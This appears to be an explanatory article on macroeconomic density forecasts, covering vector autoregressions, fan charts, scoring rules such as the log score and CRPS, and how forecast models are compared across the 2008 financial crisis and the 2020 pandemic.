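# How well macroeconomic density forecasts performed in the financial crisis and the pandemic

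## Density forecasts and the two crises that tested them

A density forecast is a probability distribution for a future economic value, such as next year's inflation or next quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP), based on the data available at the time. A point forecast is a single number, usually the mean or median of such a distribution. The difference matters to anyone planning for bad outcomes, because two forecasters may both expect growth of 2 percent while one puts the chance of a contraction at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent.

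The financial crisis of 2008-2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic were the hardest tests of density forecasts in recent decades. Models that did well in one crisis, or in the calm years between, often lost their lead in the next period, and much of the research since then has been about why.

Some density forecasts come from surveys. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which began in 1968, collects probabilities that annual growth and inflation will fall within various ranges and that output will shrink in a given quarter. In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Philadelphia Fed, 2026), the median forecast for growth in that quarter was 2.5 percent at an annual rate. The panel put the risk of a contraction that quarter at 13.3 percent, down from 25.1 percent three months earlier, and the risk for the fourth quarter at 20.0 percent. In *November Survey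 of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, Chinn (2026) summarized the next round as continued growth with a low probability of a quarterly contraction.

Central banks more often publish fan charts, graphs in which shaded bands spread out from the latest data to show the range of likely outcomes. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, listed the central banks of Canada, England, Norway, South Africa and Sweden among the regular publishers. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, recounts that the Bank of England replaced its central projection and fan chart with one "illustrative scenario" in May 2020, and that its April 2026 report again had no central forecast, only three scenarios. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had recommended retiring the chart in an outside review, and Aikman and Barwell (2026) describe how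 that proposal was received. Taylor, who sits on the Bank's rate-setting committee, defends the chart as a reminder that point forecasts are fragile, and attributes its poor reputation mainly to errors in the centre and the skew. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, find the inflation fans fairly well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agreed with observed frequencies, and the GDP fans less so.

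### How a vector autoregression produces a density

Many of the models in this field build on the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several variables from their own and each other's past values. A minimal example has two variables, GDP growth g (percent, annual rate) and the unemployment rate u (percent), and looks back one quarter. With coefficients invented for illustration:

g(t) = 0.4 + 0.3 g(t−1) + 0.2 u(t−1) + shock to growth

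u(t) = 0.7 − 0.1 g(t−1) + 0.9 u(t−1) + shock to unemployment

Suppose GDP shrank at a 2 percent rate last quarter and unemployment stood at 6 percent. With both shocks at their average of zero, the first equation gives growth of 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.0 percent, and the second gives unemployment of 6.3 percent. Putting those two numbers back into the equations gives a forecast for the following quarter of about 2.0 percent growth, with unemployment still near 6.3 percent. Far enough ahead, the forecasts settle at the model's steady state of 2 percent growth and 5 percent unemployment.

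Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, writes the general case, leaving out the intercepts, as

X(t) = B X(t−1) + C ε(t)

where X holds the variables and ε the shocks, each scaled to a variance of one. C sets how hard a shock hits on arrival. B sets how it then spreads and how long it lasts. If a forecaster knew B and C exactly, the best forecast h periods ahead would be B multiplied by itself h times and applied to today's X.

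Nobody knows the coefficients exactly. The example above has four slope coefficients, but a monthly model with six variables and twelve lags has 432, as Ho points out, and a few decades of data are not enough to estimate that many precisely. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) adds a prior, which sets out, before looking at the data, which coefficient values are plausible and how firmly to hold to them. Estimation then amounts to averaging the prior and the data, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Suppose the prior for the effect of last quarter's growth on this quarter's is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the estimate from the data alone is 0.45 with the same standard deviation. The combined estimate is then 0.35. With four times as much data, the standard deviation of the data estimate halves, and the combined estimate moves to 0.41.

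Clark used the common Minnesota prior, which assumes that each variable depends mostly on its own latest value and pulls the other coefficients toward zero. He centred the own-lag coefficient on 0.25 for GDP growth and on 0.8 for unemployment, inflation and the interest rate. In some of his models, another prior pulled long-run growth toward 3 percent.

A Bayesian estimate of a model's coefficients is a distribution, which makes a density forecast easy to simulate. The computer draws one set of coefficients from that distribution, draws random shocks for every quarter of the forecast, and runs the equations forward to get one possible future. It then repeats this with new coefficients and shocks. Clark kept 10,000 such futures for each forecast. Their distribution at any date is the density forecast, their mean is the point forecast, and the share with negative growth is the probability of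 a contraction.

The spread therefore comes from future shocks and from uncertainty about the coefficients. The growth shock in the example might have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the coefficient on past growth one of 0.1, with everything else known. After a quarter of −2 percent growth, the uncertain coefficient then contributes only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, so nearly all the spread comes from the shocks. The density for next quarter is close to a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 2. About 31 percent of it lies below zero, and the middle 70 percent runs from −1.1 to 3.1. The coefficient's share of the spread grows as the last observation moves further from zero. This hardly matters in ordinary times but mattered a great deal in 2020.

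### Horizon, sample and vintage

A forecast's horizon is how many months or quarters ahead it extends. Clark evaluated horizons of one quarter, two quarters, one year and two years. GDP figures arrive late, so a forecaster in the middle of a quarter has data only up to the previous one, and Clark's "one-quarter-ahead" forecast is for the quarter already under way.

To test how well a model would have forecast in the past, researchers re-estimate it and forecast again at each date, using only earlier data. An expanding sample keeps the same starting point and adds one quarter each time. Clark's expanding sample began in 1961, so his first forecast, for early 1985, used 24 years of data and his last, for the third quarter of 2008, used more than 47. The usual alternative is a rolling sample of fixed length, 80 quarters in his case, which drops the oldest quarter as it adds a new one. An expanding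 sample gives steadier coefficients, but old periods of turbulence or calm continue to affect the estimates permanently.

Earlier data must also mean the figures as they were published at the time, because statistical agencies revise GDP for years. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) therefore provides vintages, which are snapshots of the data as they stood in each quarter. Revisions can be large. For the fourth quarter of 2008, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, first announced a fall of 3.8 percent at an annual rate. A month later, it revised the fall to 6.2 percent in *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (BEA, 2009). The technical note (BEA, 2009) attributes part of the change to new Census figures, which lowered the estimate of inventory investment.

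The revision of −2.4 percentage points for late 2008 was unusual. Based on revisions from 1996 to 2018, BEA (2021) calculates that 90 percent of revisions between the first and second estimates should lie between −0.94 and +1.14 points. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports a more ordinary revision for the third quarter of 2026, up 0.9 points to 4.3 percent. Anyone grading a density forecast has to choose which estimate counts as the outcome. Clark used the second available estimate, reasoning that forecasters in 1985 could not have foreseen later changes in how statisticians define output.

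### Wrong centre, wrong width

A density forecast can fail because its centre or its width is wrong. A density that is too narrow assigns almost no probability to forecast errors of ordinary size, while one that is too wide covers the outcome but provides little information about it.

A constant-variance model assumes that shocks have the same typical size in every period, so its density forecasts are typically too wide or too narrow. US growth and inflation were much steadier during the Great Moderation, from the mid-1980s until shortly before the financial crisis, than they had been before. Clark argued that a constant-variance model fitted to 1960-2006, which combines the turbulent 1970s with these calm years, would probably produce densities for 2007 that were far too wide. A model fitted to 1985-2008 would probably produce densities for 2009 that were too narrow. His own results for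 1985-2008 support the claim that densities would be too wide in calm years. At the one-quarter horizon, the 70 percent intervals from a constant-variance BVAR with an expanding sample contained between 84 and 95 percent of outcomes, depending on the variable. His remedy was stochastic volatility, which lets the typical size of shocks change gradually over time.

Errors of centre and width can also offset each other, so that an interval contains about the right share of outcomes. Clark gives the example of forecasts for the federal funds rate, the US central bank's policy rate, from a BVAR with a rolling sample. Two years ahead, 70.5 percent of outcomes fell inside the 70 percent interval, but 27.3 percent fell below it and only 2.2 percent above it, where a sound forecast would have about 15 percent on each side. The model's steady state for the interest rate was too high, and its forecasts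 overshot by 1.25 percentage points on average. The interval was probably also too wide, so it still contained about 70 percent of outcomes. Counting hits is therefore a weak test on its own, and researchers also use scoring rules, which evaluate the whole distribution against the outcome.

### The two crises compared

US GDP fell by at most about 2 percent in any single quarter of the Great Recession, which began in December 2007 and included the financial crisis. It fell by 9 percent in the second quarter of 2020, according to *How Macroeconomic Forecasters Adjusted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ho 2021). Official releases usually quote annual rates, meaning the change if a quarter's pace continued for a year. At an annual rate, the largest quarterly fall in the Great Recession was about 8 percent. Ho puts the 2020 fall at 33 percent, more than four times as large as any other quarterly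 drop since 1948.

Monthly figures were even further from past experience. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports that payroll employment fell by about 15 percent from March to April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. In the same month real income rose by about 12 percent, three times its previous record. Jobs and incomes ordinarily move together, so a model fitted to earlier recessions would have had trouble with the direction of the change as well as its size.

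The financial crisis built up over several quarters. Energy prices had already made inflation more volatile in the years before the recession, and credit markets showed strain before the worst output figures. GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2008 and much faster in the fourth, so a forecaster who re-estimated a model each quarter had some bad data before the worst arrived. The shocks were also of a familiar kind. Ho cites work by James Stock and Mark Watson, who attributed the Great Recession to large shocks rather than to a change in the structure of the economy.

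The pandemic came from outside the economy and hit within weeks. In April 2020, forecasters had quarterly GDP data only up to the end of 2019. Much of the fall in output then reversed almost as fast. Ho puts growth in the third quarter of 2020 at 38 percent, annualized, which together with the 33 percent fall would leave output only about 2 percent below its first-quarter level. Nearly everything in his equation had changed. Many layoffs were temporary, so the initial shock to unemployment faded faster than in the past (B closer to zero). The speed of social distancing made the changes larger and more sudden (a bigger C), and infections became a source of shocks that had played no part in recent business cycles.

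Experience of the first crisis was therefore a poor guide to the second. Claudia Foroni, Massimiliano Marcellino and Dalibor Stevanović corrected their April 2020 forecasts using the errors that the same models had made in the Great Recession. Ho reports that the corrected forecasts showed an annualized fall of about 10 percent in the second quarter and another of about 5 percent in the third. The second-quarter slump was far deeper, and the third quarter brought a rebound. Giorgio Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti added a separate COVID-19 shock to their model but assumed that its effects would spread through the economy as those of earlier shocks had. The quick recovery of unemployment and consumption fell outside even their 95 percent bands. Ho argues that they could have allowed for a shorter-lived shock, a possibility widely discussed at the time, and that this would have widened the bands.

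The two-variable model from earlier has the same problem. After a quarter with growth of −33 percent and unemployment of 13 percent, it forecasts growth of 0.4 − 9.9 + 2.6 = −6.9 percent for the next quarter. The uncertain coefficient now contributes 0.1 × 33 = 3.3 points of spread, up from 0.2 after a mild contraction, and the standard deviation of the density nearly doubles, to 3.9. Growth of 38 percent is still more than eleven standard deviations from the centre. When the forecaster re-estimates the model on an expanding sample, the extreme quarter also shifts the coefficients. Carriero and colleagues point out that leaving that quarter out of the estimation only partly solves the problem, because the next forecast still starts from the last observed value.

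## Scoring a density forecast when an extreme value arrives

Researchers grade density forecasts with scoring rules, formulas that assign a number to a forecast distribution based on the value that later occurred. They average that number over many periods and prefer the model with the better average. One extreme quarter can determine the average under some rules and hardly change it under others, so two studies of the same forecasts using different rules can favor different models.

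### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is the natural logarithm of the density f that the forecast gave to the outcome y:

log score = log f(y)

Higher is better. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

log score = −0.92 − log σ − ½ ((y − μ)/σ)²

The log score penalizes a wide forecast through log σ in every period, and a narrow one through the squared term when the outcome y is far from the mean. Because the score depends only on the density at y, it ignores the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, as Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*.

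The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability of an outcome at or below some threshold z. Once the outcome is known, that event has either happened (1) or not (0), and the squared gap between F(z) and the 1 or 0 is the Brier score, a standard grade for yes-or-no forecasts. The CRPS adds up these squared gaps over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

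where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the units are those of the variable, so percentage points for growth. An equivalent formula is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and E is an average over such draws. Probability placed near the outcome improves the score even if none of it falls exactly there. For a point forecast, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

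The table gives the scores of two hypothetical normal forecasts of growth after a calm quarter with growth of 2.5 percent and after an extreme quarter with growth of −30 percent. Both forecasts have a mean of 2 percent, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the wide one has a standard deviation of 10.

| Score | Calm, narrow | Calm, wide | Extreme, narrow | Extreme, wide |
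|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.64 | −3.22 | −129.6 | −8.3 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.52 | 2.35 | 30.9 | 26.4 |

On the log score, the narrow forecast leads by 1.58 points in each calm quarter and trails by 121.3 in the extreme one, so it takes about 77 calm quarters to offset the extreme quarter. On the CRPS, it leads by 1.83 in each calm quarter and trails by 4.51 in the extreme one, so it takes only two or three.

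After 40 calm quarters and one extreme quarter, the wide forecast has the better total log score, but the narrow one has the better average CRPS. Carriero and colleagues compare models by the log Bayes factor, which is the sum over time of one model's one-step log scores minus another's. The log Bayes factor for the narrow forecast over the wide one falls from +63 after the calm quarters to −58 after the extreme one. The average CRPS over all 41 quarters, where lower is better, is 1.26 for the narrow forecast and 2.93 for the wide one.

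The scores differ so much because the log score of a normal forecast falls with the square of the forecast error, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the error. When the outcome y is far outside a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS is close to |y − μ| − 0.56σ. Both forecasts are centred 32 points from the outcome, and that distance accounts for most of the CRPS. The wider forecast's extra 8 points of standard deviation lower it by only 4.5.

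### Why a proper score cannot be gamed

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if every other distribution gives a worse expected score. Both the log score and the CRPS are strictly proper for the forecasts considered here.

A small change to a scoring rule can reward forecasters for misstating their uncertainty. Suppose a rule awarded the density f(y) itself instead of its logarithm. A forecaster who believes that growth is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 would expect 0.141 points for reporting that belief, but 0.178 for claiming a standard deviation of 1, and more still for an even narrower claim. Taking the logarithm removes this incentive. The honest forecast then has an expected log score of −2.11, against −2.92 for a claimed standard deviation of 1 and −2.43 for a claim of 4. The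 honest forecast also has the best expected CRPS, where lower is better, at 1.13, against 1.22 and 1.31 for the same two claims.

The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, while the CRPS does the reverse. Forecasting half the true standard deviation worsens the log score by 0.81, and forecasting double worsens it by 0.32. The corresponding penalties on the CRPS are 0.09 and 0.18. The CRPS penalty also grows with the size of the shocks. If the true standard deviation is 10, forecasting double still worsens the log score by 0.32, but the CRPS penalty rises fivefold to 0.92. An average CRPS therefore gives more weight to the same proportional error in width in turbulent periods than in calm ones.

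### Coverage and the probability integral transform

Scores rank forecasts against each other. Researchers who want to know whether a single model's probabilities are right use calibration measures instead. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred:

PIT = F(y)

With growth of 2.5 percent, the PIT value is 0.60 for the narrow forecast and 0.52 for the wide one. If the forecast probabilities are right, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over time, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Too many values near 0 and 1 suggest that the densities are too narrow, while too many near 0.5 suggest that they are too wide.

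Interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast interval, is a simpler check, but it can look right for the wrong reasons, as it did for Clark's interest rate forecasts. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, therefore also report the average length of the intervals and use Peter Christoffersen's test for whether misses cluster. For the US federal funds rate between 1980 and 2013, about the right share of outcomes fell inside their intervals, but the misses often clustered, so a user would find the intervals failing several quarters in a row.

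Calibration alone is a poor guide to how informative a forecast is. Someone who issues the long-run distribution of growth every quarter may be perfectly calibrated and still tell users nothing new. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated outcomes of which one third of the variance was predictable. The unchanging long-run forecast and an ideal forecast that used the predictable part were both calibrated, but the long-run forecast had an average CRPS of 0.57, against 0.46 for the ideal one.

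Calibration measures are also insensitive to the size of a miss. The narrow forecast has a 70 percent interval from about −0.1 to 4.1. Growth of −1 percent and growth of −30 percent each count as one miss, and in a sample of 41 quarters either one lowers coverage by 2.4 percentage points. A forecast can therefore have good coverage over a sample that includes 2020 even if it missed by an enormous amount in a single quarter.

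### Why scoring only the crisis quarters misleads

Lerch and colleagues show that comparing models by their average scores over only the worst quarters favours forecasters who always predict calamity, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, an "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to the centre of the ideal forecast in every period. Over all 10,000 outcomes, its average CRPS was 2.05, more than four times that of the ideal forecast. Over the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist forecast did better, scoring 0.79 against 0.96 for the ideal forecast. The ranking by log score reversed in the same way.

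A proper score becomes improper when it is computed only for certain outcomes, because forecasters then score best by putting all probability on those outcomes. The narrow distribution above implies a 16 percent chance of a contraction. A forecaster who believes this distribution, but is scored only when output shrinks, does best by forecasting a contraction with certainty.

The effect also appears in real data. For US GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 1985 to mid-2011, Lerch and colleagues found an average CRPS of 0.292 for a model with drifting coefficients and volatility and 0.330 for a constant-variance model. When they kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the sample, the constant-variance model did slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659. On the comparable subset of high-inflation quarters, all four of their models seemed to forecast inflation better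 a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense. Choosing a crisis window after seeing its outcomes can introduce a milder form of the same bias.

### Scores that emphasize the tail

Several proper scores put more weight on bad outcomes without discarding the other quarters. The quantile score grades one point of the distribution. If q is the forecast's quantile at level τ, then

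quantile score = (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(q − y)

and lower is better. At the 5 percent level, each point by which the outcome falls below q costs 0.95, and each point by which it exceeds q costs 0.05. These unequal penalties make the true 5 percent quantile the best thing to report. Averaging the score over all levels and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

In 2011, Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS:

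threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome, which keeps the score proper. Setting w to 1 for thresholds up to zero and to 0 above concentrates the score on contractions. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes this as the most widely used of the threshold-weighted scores. It can be computed by replacing every value above zero, in both the forecast and the outcome, with zero and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (2025) gives the mirror-image result for the upper tail of a normal forecast.

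Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed the censored likelihood score in the same year. For the lower tail below a threshold r, it equals

log f(y) if y ≤ r, and log(1 − F(r)) if y > r

The censored likelihood score equals the ordinary log score in a bad quarter. In any other quarter, it depends only on the total probability that the forecast gave to a bad outcome.

With the threshold at zero growth, the two forecasts from the earlier example score as follows. The last column gives the number of calm quarters that the extreme quarter outweighs.

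| Score | Calm, narrow | Calm, wide | Extreme, narrow | Extreme, wide | Calm quarters outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent quantile score | 0.19 | 0.85 | 27.3 | 14.8 | 19 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.01 | 0.74 | 29.7 | 24.6 | 7 |
| Censored likelihood (higher is better) | −0.17 | −0.55 | −129.6 | −8.3 | 325 |

The threshold-weighted CRPS is still far less sensitive to the extreme quarter than the unweighted log score, so choosing a tail-weighted score does not determine how much one such quarter should count. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that quantile scores can give too much weight to heavy-tailed cases, and that scores like the censored likelihood may do this less because they do not depend on the scale of the tail.

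Tail weighting is most useful when two forecasts are wrong in opposite tails. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) compares a forecast that is right in the upper tail but too heavy in the lower tail with one that has the reverse problem. Several scores that could not distinguish the two forecasts could do so once weighted, particularly at high thresholds.

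Weighting can also mislead when the sample contains no disaster. US growth did not come close to −15 percent at an annual rate in any quarter between 1948 and 2019. With a threshold of −15, the narrow forecast would have lost almost nothing on the censored likelihood score in each of those quarters, while the wide one, which gives such a collapse a probability of 4.5 percent, would have lost about 0.05. Lerch and colleagues explain that the forecast with the thinner tail always wins when no outcome crosses the threshold. In their simulations with heavy-tailed data, raising the threshold made weighted scores more likely to favour the wrong forecast. They also found that weighted scores did not consistently separate good forecasts from bad ones better than unweighted scores did.

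### Computing scores from simulated draws

The formulas assume that f and F are known, but a Bayesian model usually supplies thousands of simulated futures instead. For the CRPS, averages over these simulations can replace the expectations in the formula E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The log score depends on the density's height at the outcome, but there may be no draws far in the tail. A common workaround, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every draw and averages the curves. With 10,000 draws from the narrow forecast, a standard rule gives each curve a standard deviation of 0.34. The lowest draw will typically be near −5.7, so an outcome of −30 is more than 70 of those standard deviations from the nearest draw, and the estimated log score is around −2,600 instead of −129.6. Another set of random draws could change this estimate by hundreds of points. *Evaluating probabilistic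 forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which describes a software package for computing scores, also cautions that the result in the tails may depend heavily on the width chosen for the curves.

Another shortcut is to fit one normal distribution to the draws, which is stable but discards the shape of the tails. Suppose volatility is uncertain, so that half of a model's parameter draws imply a standard deviation of 2 and half imply 10, always with mean 2. The exact log score for −30 is −9.0. A single normal distribution with the same overall variance gives −12.7, which understates the density the model assigned to the extreme value.

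Krüger and colleagues recommend using the model's own formulas. Once the parameters and volatilities are fixed, the forecast density for the next period is often exactly normal. The computer evaluates that density at the outcome for each parameter draw θ(i), averages the m results and only then takes the logarithm:

log score ≈ log [ (1/m) Σ f(y | θ(i)) ]

In the example, this means averaging the densities of the narrow and wide forecasts, which gives the exact log score of −9.0. Averaging their log scores instead would give −69.

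Averaging exact conditional densities improves accuracy considerably. Krüger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which they knew the true forecast distribution. Under the log score, 50 draws with exact densities did better than 20,000 draws with kernel estimation, and under the CRPS it took 150. They then forecast US GDP growth for 74 quarters between 1996 and 2014, running the same model 16 times with different random numbers. The scores from averaged exact densities varied least between runs. The method requires a known formula for the conditional density, which may not exist when the forecast variable is a complicated transformation of those in the model. They suggest computing the CRPS directly from the draws in that case.

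Some noise can remain if only a few draws imply enough volatility to make the outcome plausible. Carriero and colleagues therefore simulate several values of next month's volatility for each parameter draw. Some of their models also include an outlier state, a factor that multiplies the size of a shock for a single month and can take 20 values. They calculate the density under each value and average the results using the model's probabilities, rather than drawing the factor at random. They report that this "vastly" improves accuracy, especially for extreme observations. Their 16 variables have about 6.55 × 10²⁰ possible combinations of outlier states, but the calculation can handle each variable separately.

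### Which score to use in a crisis sample

Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues prefer the CRPS because it gives credit for probability close to the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers. In a sample with one or two crises, the ranking of models therefore reflects most of the quarters, not only the worst ones. The units of the CRPS are also easier to interpret than those of the log score.

Another argument for the CRPS is that the log score depends heavily on the assumed shape of the forecast's tail when the outcome is this far from the centre. Suppose the narrow forecast is replaced by a mixture that gives it a weight of 99.9 percent and the wide forecast 0.1 percent. This lowers the log score by less than 0.001 in a calm quarter, but raises it from −129.6 to about −15 in the extreme quarter. A long run of calm data could hardly show whether the extra 0.1 percent belongs in the forecast. The narrow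 forecast's very low score therefore comes largely from assuming a normal tail, and may reveal little about how well the model otherwise describes the economy.

Defenders of the log score can use the same example. Many users of density forecasts fear tail failures most, so it is reasonable for a score to encourage a small change that guards against them. The CRPS gives almost no credit for this change, which improves the score in the extreme quarter by only 0.006, from a total of 30.9. The original narrow forecast gave growth of −30 percent or worse a probability of less than one in 10⁵⁷, and the wide one about one in 1,500. That difference is enormous for a bank or a finance ministry preparing for disasters, but the narrow forecast's CRPS is only 17 percent higher than the wide one's.

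The problem does not disappear in a longer sample. If shocks have a standard deviation of 2 in 99 percent of quarters and 20 in the rest, a forecaster who ignores the rare turbulent quarters has an average CRPS about 0.0004 worse than that of the true distribution, which scores about 1.27. The forecaster's average log score is about 0.4 worse. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) proves more generally that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come as close as one likes to the true distribution's expected CRPS, even if the CRPS is weighted.

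Krüger and colleagues consider the choice between the two scores "ultimately subjective". For a crisis sample, it depends largely on what the forecast is used for. A central bank that wants reliable bands for most quarters can reasonably use the CRPS, while someone who must judge the odds of a collapse needs the log score or a censored version of it. If dropping one quarter reverses a log-score ranking, the reversal is mainly evidence about how the models treat tails. A better CRPS over the same sample is weak evidence that a model's tail probabilities are sound.

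Reporting several scores makes such trade-offs visible. In *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) computed the log score, the CRPS, quantile scores and both tail-weighted scores for five forecasting methods on simulated data with bubbles and crashes. They set the tail thresholds without using the outcomes and scored the whole sample. One method was best in 294 of 300 comparisons, so the choice of score hardly affected which method came first, but it had more effect on how the others ranked. In the simulation with the heaviest tails, FlexZBoost, a machine-learning method, came second of the five on the CRPS and last on the log score.

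## Comparing models across calm and crisis periods

An average score over a long sample combines quarters in which a model beat its rivals with quarters in which it did worse. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, therefore recommends measuring performance over parts of the sample. She cites Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright, who found that the predictors that would have helped in the Great Recession differed from those that helped in normal times. Researchers typically record the difference between a model's score and a benchmark's in each quarter, plot the running sum of those differences, split the sample into periods and test whether chance could explain the gaps.

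### The benchmark and the score differences

A model can look good because the benchmark it is measured against is weak. Huber and Koop (2023), in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, compared BVARs whose shocks can follow almost any distribution with a benchmark 28-variable BVAR that had stochastic volatility and normally distributed shocks. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts of GDP growth, the seven-variable version of the flexible model beat this benchmark by an average of 0.039 log-score points, while a seven-variable model with normal shocks beat it by 0.278. Only a comparison between models of the same size isolates the effect of the shock distribution. In that comparison, the flexible model would have trailed by 0.239 points on growth but led by 1.244 on unemployment.

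Once the benchmark B is fixed, the score difference for a rival model A in quarter t is

d(t) = score of A(t) − score of B(t)

Both forecasts must have the same horizon, use the same data vintage and be scored against the same outcome. A positive d favours A under the log score, but a negative d favours A under the CRPS or squared errors, where lower is better.

### Reading a running sum

The running sum adds up the differences to date:

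D(t) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(t)

For one-step log scores, this is the log Bayes factor. The table follows an invented comparison over 100 quarters.

| Period | Quarters | Average difference | Running sum at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000-2007 | 32 | +0.05 | +1.6 |
| 2008-2009 | 8 | −0.50 | −2.4 |
| 2010-2019 | 40 | +0.05 | −0.4 |
| 2020-2021 | 8 | +1.25 | +9.6 |
| 2022-2024 | 12 | −0.10 | +8.4 |

On a plot, the slope is model A's average lead per quarter, so the line rises gently through the calm years and falls ten times as steeply in 2008-2009. A jump is the contribution of a single quarter. If the second quarter of 2020 contributed 11 points, model A would finish at −2.6 without that quarter instead of +8.4. A reversal in the line's direction means that the other model has started to do better on average, as the benchmark does from 2022, even though the line stays well above zero.

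The height of the line depends on where the sum starts. Starting in 2010 would raise the final value to 10.8 but leave every later slope unchanged. Slopes and jumps are therefore more informative than whether the line is above zero.

Huber and Koop plotted running sums of joint log scores for growth, unemployment and inflation from 1977 to early 2022. By the end, their flexible models with stochastic volatility had outscored the benchmark at all three model sizes, for forecasts both one quarter and one year ahead. Most of the lead came from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the smallest version, with four variables, beat the benchmark. That advantage may come more from the model's small size than from its flexible shocks, since the benchmark had seven times as many variables.

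### Where a crisis begins and ends

Studies that split the sample into calm and crisis periods choose different dates. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, use eight quarters for each crisis: the first quarter of 2008 to the fourth quarter of 2009 for the financial crisis, and the first quarter of 2020 to the fourth quarter of 2021 for the pandemic. Extending the financial-crisis window to the end of 2014 would add 20 quarters of slow recovery with interest rates near zero.

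If a model leads another by 1 point in every quarter of 2008-2009 and trails it by 0.5 points in every quarter of 2010-2014, it wins by 8 points over 2008-2009 but loses by 2 points over 2008-2014. Both results are correct, but only the first shows how the models compared during the collapse.

Rossi's plot of US growth forecasts made three quarters ahead shows the same pattern for the Federal Reserve and the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. Both badly underestimated the recession, the survey by more than the Federal Reserve. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery by more than the survey did. The Federal Reserve therefore looks more accurate when the evaluation period ends in 2009, and each added quarter of recovery improves the survey's relative accuracy.

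The end date of the evaluation period can matter just as much in the pandemic. Hiraki and colleagues found that one group of their models forecast prices better at first and another group did better in 2021, so a different group could have come out ahead if the evaluation had ended in December 2020.

At longer horizons, researchers must also decide whether to select crisis forecasts by the date they were made or by the date of the outcome. With a one-year horizon and a 2008-2009 window, selecting by outcome date includes forecasts for 2008 made in 2007. Selecting by forecast date replaces these with forecasts for 2010, which changes half of the eight quarters.

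### Testing the average difference

The standard test of whether a lead could be due to chance is the Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero. The statistic is

t = √n × d̄ / σ̂

where n is the number of forecasts, d̄ the average difference and σ̂ an estimate of the long-run standard deviation of the differences. In a large sample t is approximately standard normal if the null is true, so a value beyond ±1.96 rejects it at the 5 percent level.

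One-year-ahead forecasts from successive quarters share most of their shocks, so their errors tend to move together. For forecasts h quarters ahead, a common variance estimate therefore adds covariances:

σ̂² = γ(0) + 2 [γ(1) + … + γ(h−1)]

where γ(j) is the sample covariance between differences j quarters apart.

Lerch and colleagues applied the test to their drifting-volatility and constant-variance models of US growth and inflation. The drifting-volatility model had the better average score in all eight comparisons (two variables, two horizons and two scores), and the p-value was 0.06 or lower in seven of them. The exception was the log score for growth one year ahead, where its lead of 0.10 points per quarter had a p-value of 0.37 even with a 26-year sample.

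Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini adapted the test to density forecasts in 2007. Their statistic has the same form, but the difference is

d(t) = w(y(t)) × [log f(y(t)) − log g(y(t))]

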